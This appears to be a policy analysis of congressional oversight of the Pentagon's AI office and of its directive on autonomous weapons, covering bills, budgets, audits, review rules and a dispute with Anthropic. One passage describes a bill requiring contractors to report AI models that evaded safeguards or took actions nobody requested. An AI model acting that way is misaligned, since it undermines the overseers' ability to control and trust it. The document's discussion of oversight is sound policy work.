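In June, Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina made a more direct attempt to change the CDAO's duties by proposing to rewrite section 238 of the FY2019 NDAA, which had given JAIC its legal basis. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026) would make the CDAO responsible for preparing DoD for artificial general intelligence. The office would run war games, plan for emergencies and track China's progress. It would also assess whether DoD should build such a system itself in a secure central project.

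Much of this overlaps with the steering committee's work, and an office with vacancies might struggle to do it. The amendment's accountability rules are its most useful part. The CDAO would have to give Congress measurable benchmarks for each duty and explain any benchmark it missed. It would also have to report each year how many posts it had authorized and how many it had filled.

### Two bills on military AI

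Kirsten Gillibrand, who had questioned Cyber Command's chief at the subcommittee's January hearing, introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, on June 2, 2026. The Senate referred it to the full Armed Services Committee. The bill would have DoD designate certain uses of AI as "high-consequence," including autonomous weapons and AI that supports lethal targeting, selects targets for nuclear weapons or helps with cyber operations outside DoD's own systems.

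Before DoD put such an application into operation, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that it met requirements including realistic testing, legal review, a record of known failures, a way for operators to shut the system down, and monitoring after deployment. The official could not rank below an under secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. That would rule out the CDAO, who now works for an under secretary, and leave the decision to someone who needs Senate confirmation.

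DoD would also have to notify both Armed Services committees at least 15 days before it first deploys a "category" of application, or within 48 hours afterward in extraordinary circumstances. Read literally, this requirement might not cover a new targeting tool in a category that the military already uses. Congress would learn more if DoD had to give notice of each major system.

Banks and Gillibrand's Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would apply to companies with DoD AI deals worth $100 million or more, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. They would have to tell DoD how they protect their models and who can access the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They would also have to disclose cases in which a model had evaded safeguards or taken actions nobody requested. A company would have to report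 a national security incident, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior once it judged the problem material. It would also have to certify at least every 90 days that its information was still accurate and complete.

The bill resembles Jason Matheny's 2023 suggestion to the subcommittee that DoD use its contracts to make AI developers protect their models from theft, but it also covers how the models behave. In 2025 DoD signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, so the threshold seems aimed at suppliers of that size. A smaller company could escape the rules while selling DoD a model for very sensitive work. The rules also rely heavily on self-reporting. A company decides when a vulnerability is material, and the seven days start only then, so DoD would need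 a way to check that judgment.

Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. Senators can also put parts of them into an NDAA, the more common route for proposals of this kind.

### What the office does with its money

Tables in the NDAA list DoD's request for each program beside the amount Congress authorizes, and the appropriations committees publish their own tables. Anyone checking the office's budget has to compare these tables program by program, because the totals show very little.

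The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1,072.7 billion for the programs in the bill, only about $25 million below the request. Yet the committee also put about $92 billion more than the discretionary request into munitions, drones, shipbuilding and other priorities. A program the size of an AI office could lose most of its money without visibly changing the total.

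Some money bypasses the yearly bills. For FY2027, the administration wanted $350 billion through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. The Senate's NDAA left that sum out. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, told Congress that an earlier reconciliation bill had provided billions of dollars for unmanned systems, where his office supports other parts of DoD.

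Stanley described the office's work to the House subcommittee on cyber, information technologies and innovation on May 14, 2026. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), he said the Maven Smart System had more than 50,000 users and, together with the office's data platform, had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran. GenAI.mil had 1.2 million users and had deployed 60,000 AI agents. The office had cut the time to award some flexible contracts from years to as little as 45 days. Stanley also described a planned network of computing centers, ranging from sites of more than 100 megawatts on federal land to portable units for the front line.

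These large numbers mostly measure activity. Stanley gave no error rate for the targeting systems. He said they had shortened targeting timelines "from days into seconds," and a page later he said that coordinating targets in the region now took hours instead of weeks. The two claims may describe different steps, but he did not explain the difference. DoD had trained about 30,000 people on GenAI.mil, or one for every 40 users.

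He told the House members that the necessary investments would be "significant" but gave no total for the office and no cost for any of its projects. Members could not have judged from his statement whether Maven or the computing centers were good value. Detailed costs belong in DoD's budget documents, but at a posture hearing members can make the head of the office defend them in person.

### What the auditors found

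Auditors have spent more time on the CDAO's rules and staffing than on its products. The DoD Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, planned to examine both the office's policies and how it bought and developed AI. The evaluators found the policies so incomplete that they dropped purchases from the review and focused on the missing documents. Their report, *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2024), therefore does not assess whether the office bought well.

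Its main finding was that the office's charter, due by June 1, 2022, was still a draft two years later. Officials blamed the amount of coordination involved and a shortage of staff to publish policies. Officials from the CDAO and the CIO's office told the evaluators that the delay had caused confusion over the CDAO's role. The CDAO's representative neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, but resolved one of them by supplying a finished plan for carrying out DoD's AI strategy. DoD issued the charter the same month.

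GAO had already raised the problem of unclear roles in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which made seven recommendations. DoD accepted them all and, by GAO's count, has carried out six, including those on common terminology and a plan for its inventory of AI projects. Another of the six called for a plan to bring users onto the Joint Common Foundation, JAIC's platform for building AI. DoD later abandoned the platform, but GAO accepted its replacements as meeting the purpose. The recommendation still open is for DoD to define who does what when its organizations work together on AI. The 2025 realignment required another revision of the charter, and in August 2026 officials estimated that they would finish by April 2027, five years after GAO made the recommendation.

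DoD has made less progress on the workforce recommendations. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that DoD could not fully identify which of its people worked on AI or which jobs needed AI skills. Without that count, the department cannot say how many specialists it lacks. DoD only partly agreed with GAO's three recommendations. GAO considers one partly addressed and has closed none. DoD said it needed more money to finish the work.

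House committee reports prompted both of those audits. The Senate Armed Services Committee's report on its FY2025 bill prompted the next one, though the citation does not link the request to the Cybersecurity subcommittee. That audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 14, 2026), examines "Responsible AI," DoD's program for making its AI safe and trustworthy. CDAO officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026. Twenty-nine of the 64 tasks in the program's 2022 plan were still incomplete in April 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the audit.

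The CDAO's Responsible AI staff has ten authorized posts, including an AI ethicist, and seven were still vacant in February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill them while the office restructured after its move under Research and Engineering. The department had said the move would let the office concentrate on delivery, but the restructuring has also held up hiring for responsible AI work.

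The council that coordinates Responsible AI across DoD stopped meeting in late 2024, months before the realignment, so the realignment does not explain everything. The council resumed meeting in August 2025, the same month as the realignment. CDAO officials attributed the gap to other priorities, including work on a guide to generative AI. Officials from four parts of DoD told GAO that during the gap they had problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning what others were doing while it built its own system of oversight.

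GAO recommended that the CDAO deal with the staffing shortage and write a charter to keep the council from lapsing again. Bot Mutiny reported that DoD agreed to both in an email. DoD also agreed in 2022 to define roles for AI work and has yet to finish, so its agreement alone is weak evidence that it will act. GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering DoD to carry out earlier GAO recommendations on collaboration and the workforce. The NDAA would be the natural place for such an order, but GAO published the suggestion four months after the Senate committee approved its FY2027 bill.

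## Oversight of the directive on autonomy in weapons

Congress has also used three successive NDAAs to track Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. DoD issued the directive in 2012 and revised it on January 25, 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, calls the revision the first major update in a decade in an annotated copy. The directive is department policy, not a statute, so DoD can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

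In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, the president told Hegseth to speed up the buying of AI models and gave him 90 days to update the directive. It is unclear whether DoD met the September 3 deadline, so the directive's 2023 text may no longer be in force as of December 2026.

### What the directive permits

Contrary to common belief, the 2023 directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop" who approves each attack. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the text.

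Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator," even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer itself, as long as the operator decides what to hit. A specific group could be one particular formation of enemy tanks. A weapon instructed to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous because that category is too general.

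Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not define "appropriate." Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues quote, reads the standard as requiring people to decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it manually. A commander could meet it by assessing an area and sending in a weapon that then picks its own targets. The standard can therefore cover very different weapons, but outsiders would struggle to show that DoD had broken it.

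Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. The revision added nine pages, including a flowchart, and set up a working group to advise on reviews. But it imposed no major new limits, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported, and mainly showed developers how to get a weapon approved.

### Two reviews and a waiver

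Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve it both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

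In the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intends. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt an operator for instructions. The officials also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. In the second review, they look for proof from testing and training, and evidence that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon that behaves in unintended ways. A later version needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved.

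Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews if they have no autonomous mode. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones are also exempt if they fire only at equipment. For bases and crewed vehicles, this exemption covers only defense against attacks too fast or too numerous for slower defenses. The last exemption is for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which could include some kinds of jamming. The directive's testing rules still apply to all of these weapons.

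The directive does not cover cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, said other policies already governed them and DoD saw no need for another rule, according to DefenseScoop (2023). This is a large gap for the subcommittee, because Cyber Command could, without either review, field software that chooses its own targets. Gillibrand's S. 4656 would cover some of this software.

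In cases of "urgent military need," the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior reviews if any of the four officials who take part in them requests it. Read literally, the waiver does not cover the testing and legal reviews that other parts of the directive require, though officials in a hurry may want to shorten the tests.

It is hard to tell how often DoD has used the reviews. Human Rights Watch cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon known to have gone through the senior review. When asked about this in January 2023, a DoD official would not comment on individual systems. DoD may have built nothing that needed a review, treated its weapons as semi-autonomous, or kept the reviews secret. Congress would want to know which, because the review offers little protection if it never applies to any weapon.

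### Testing and the CDAO's duties

The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and testers must look for behavior the designers did not expect. They must also test the weapon's resistance to cyberattack and confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms with new data. If developers change the weapon after its first operational tests, it needs further testing to confirm that the safety features still work. The goal is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while completing the mission. The directive explicitly rejects the lowest possible risk as a goal, because a weapon could achieve that by never firing.

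Much of this work depends on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office sets testing standards and approves the test plans of major programs. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. The directive's requirements stayed the same, but fewer staff were left to enforce them. Congress has protected a related group, certain cyber "red teams" that attack DoD's own systems to find weaknesses. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FY2026 NDAA bars the Secretary from eliminating these teams unless he first gives Congress a certification.

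The CDAO evaluates the AI in these weapons, advises the Secretary on it and issues guidance on how to test it. It must also work with the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to turn DoD's ethical principles for AI into testable requirements. The office belongs to the working group that supports the senior reviews but has no vote in them.

The 2025 realignment made the CDAO's role more awkward because the office's new superior, Emil Michael, is one of the three officials who approve a weapon before development. If the CDAO has doubts about a weapon's AI, its advice may have to go through an official who has already approved the weapon.

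### The claim about Nagorno-Karabakh

At the subcommittee's April 2023 hearing, Rounds raised autonomous weapons while arguing against a pause in AI development. He asked whether dozens of countries had already put some AI into weapons on the battlefield. He cited the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. He said loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving at a target, had chosen what to attack there "with no human in the loop."

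Josh Lospinoso of Shift5 called Rounds's statement "exactly accurate," according to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript. Shyam Sankar of Palantir and Jason Matheny of RAND briefly agreed. Their agreement is weak evidence, because Rounds had combined a specific claim about one war with a much broader one about dozens of countries. Lospinoso then discussed the weapons other countries would develop, and nobody named a munition or a source.

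The best-known loitering munition in that war was Azerbaijan's Israeli-made Harop. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, advertises it as having an operator in the loop who can direct the attack and call it off. Some loitering munitions can also home in on radar signals by themselves, and Rounds may have had that in mind. His claim is possible but unproven, because public accounts of the war do not establish that Azerbaijan's forces let such weapons attack by themselves.

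The directive would allow DoD to build and use the weapon Rounds described, but the three officials would have to approve it before development and again before fielding, unless the Deputy Secretary granted a waiver. The weapon would count as autonomous because it would choose its own targets after launch. None of the exemptions would apply because it would attack rather than defend and would use lethal force.

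A weapon like the Harop would be semi-autonomous, and need no senior review, if an operator always picked the specific vehicle or radar to hit. If it also had a mode for searching an area and attacking any radar of a certain type, it would need both reviews, even if crews seldom used that mode. Two munitions that look identical can fall under different rules because of their software.

No one mentioned the directive in the spoken testimony at the 2022 AI hearing, and the transcript's index does not list it. The senators heard that other countries had autonomous weapons, but not that DoD's own policy allowed them.

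### The Anthropic dispute and the ordered rewrite

The directive became much more prominent in early 2026 because of a dispute between DoD and Anthropic. DoD gave Anthropic a supply-chain designation after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Anthropic's terms were stricter than the directive, which allows autonomous weapons after review, so a promise by DoD to follow its own policy would not have settled the disagreement.

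Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, according to Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations. It also bars companies from withdrawing a model that the military is already using, even over safety concerns. There is a reasonable case for these rules, since voters did not choose Anthropic to set military policy. But if suppliers cannot impose limits, more depends on the limits DoD sets for itself, and the memorandum ordered DoD to revise those within 90 days.

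A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed in a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could lead to accidents that killed American troops or civilians in allied countries. He added that an enemy might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident to get an ally to close its bases or airspace to US forces. He asked whether DoD had studied this danger and requested answers to six questions by June 26. The danger is a good reason to keep the directive's tests against enemy interference, because a weapon that works well in ordinary trials can still be easy to fool.

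DoD could also choose a modest revision. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. Even changes that look technical deserve attention. If DoD let "any tank of this model" count as a specific target group, many weapons would be classified as semi-autonomous and escape senior review.

### What DoD must tell Congress

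The three NDAAs require DoD to report to the congressional defense committees, which are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers. The subcommittee does not receive the reports directly and depends on the full committee to share them. Basumallik and colleagues describe the reporting duties as follows.

| Law | What DoD must provide | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| FY2024 NDAA | A briefing on any change to the directive and the reasons for it | 30 days after the change |
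| FY2025 NDAA | A report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those with waivers | Every year through December 31, 2029 |
| FY2026 NDAA, section 1061 | A written notice of each waiver, giving the reasons, the weapon and the expected duration | 30 days after the waiver |

The waiver notice must be unclassified, though DoD may add a classified annex. Members can discuss an unclassified notice more easily, but no one has to publish it. Similarly, if DoD issued a new directive by the September deadline, the committees should have had a briefing by early October, whether or not the public heard of it.

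All three duties apply after the fact. The 2020 war lasted 44 days, and in a war that short, a waiver notice could arrive after most of the fighting was over. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that DoD does not have to tell Congress when it extends a waiver beyond the expected date, and they recommend requiring an update.

Reports on approvals and waivers may also miss weapons that never reach the senior officials because DoD has classed them as semi-autonomous or purely defensive. That classification determines whether a weapon needs a review. The directive requires program officials to document each classification before development and again before fielding, so Congress could ask for those records without creating much new paperwork.

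### Whether reporting is enough

Reporting lets Congress object to a change in the directive but does not prevent one. Basumallik and colleagues therefore suggest that Congress consider writing all or part of the directive into law. They would let DoD keep some power to waive the rules, and suggest the law might expire after one or two years so that Congress would have to revisit it.

Both chambers' versions of the FY2027 NDAA move in this direction. The House version would give DoD a year to update its policy and would require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. The Senate version is much more detailed and sets firmer minimum standards. It repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not address the waiver, so it is unclear whether the Deputy Secretary could still grant one.

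The argument for leaving DoD free to adapt is that AI changes faster than Congress legislates, and a rule that seems sensible now could keep a useful weapon from troops who need it. Trump's memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for an annual review of the directive. The speed of change is a good reason to keep test methods and technical definitions out of statute, but a weaker reason to keep out the basic rules. DoD went ten years without a major update to the 2012 directive and then added few new limits, so the requirement for senior approval has not needed frequent revision. Congress could put that requirement into law, with a waiver for emergencies, and leave the technical details to DoD.

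Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command gives Congress a practical reason to decide soon. The command, which he announced on September 30, 2026, would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters with "service-like authorities." It is due to reach its first operational stage by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress, and the project's leaders plan to discuss its powers with members by December 31. They wrote that Hegseth can delegate his existing authorities if no legislation follows.

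The 2023 directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies responsible for submitting weapons for review. Other combatant commands must use weapons as approved, but the directive was not written for commands that develop their own. The new command's weapons would still need senior approval, but nobody in the command would be explicitly required to request it. DoD could fix this by adding the command to the directive's list, and Congress could make that a condition of the powers Hegseth wants.
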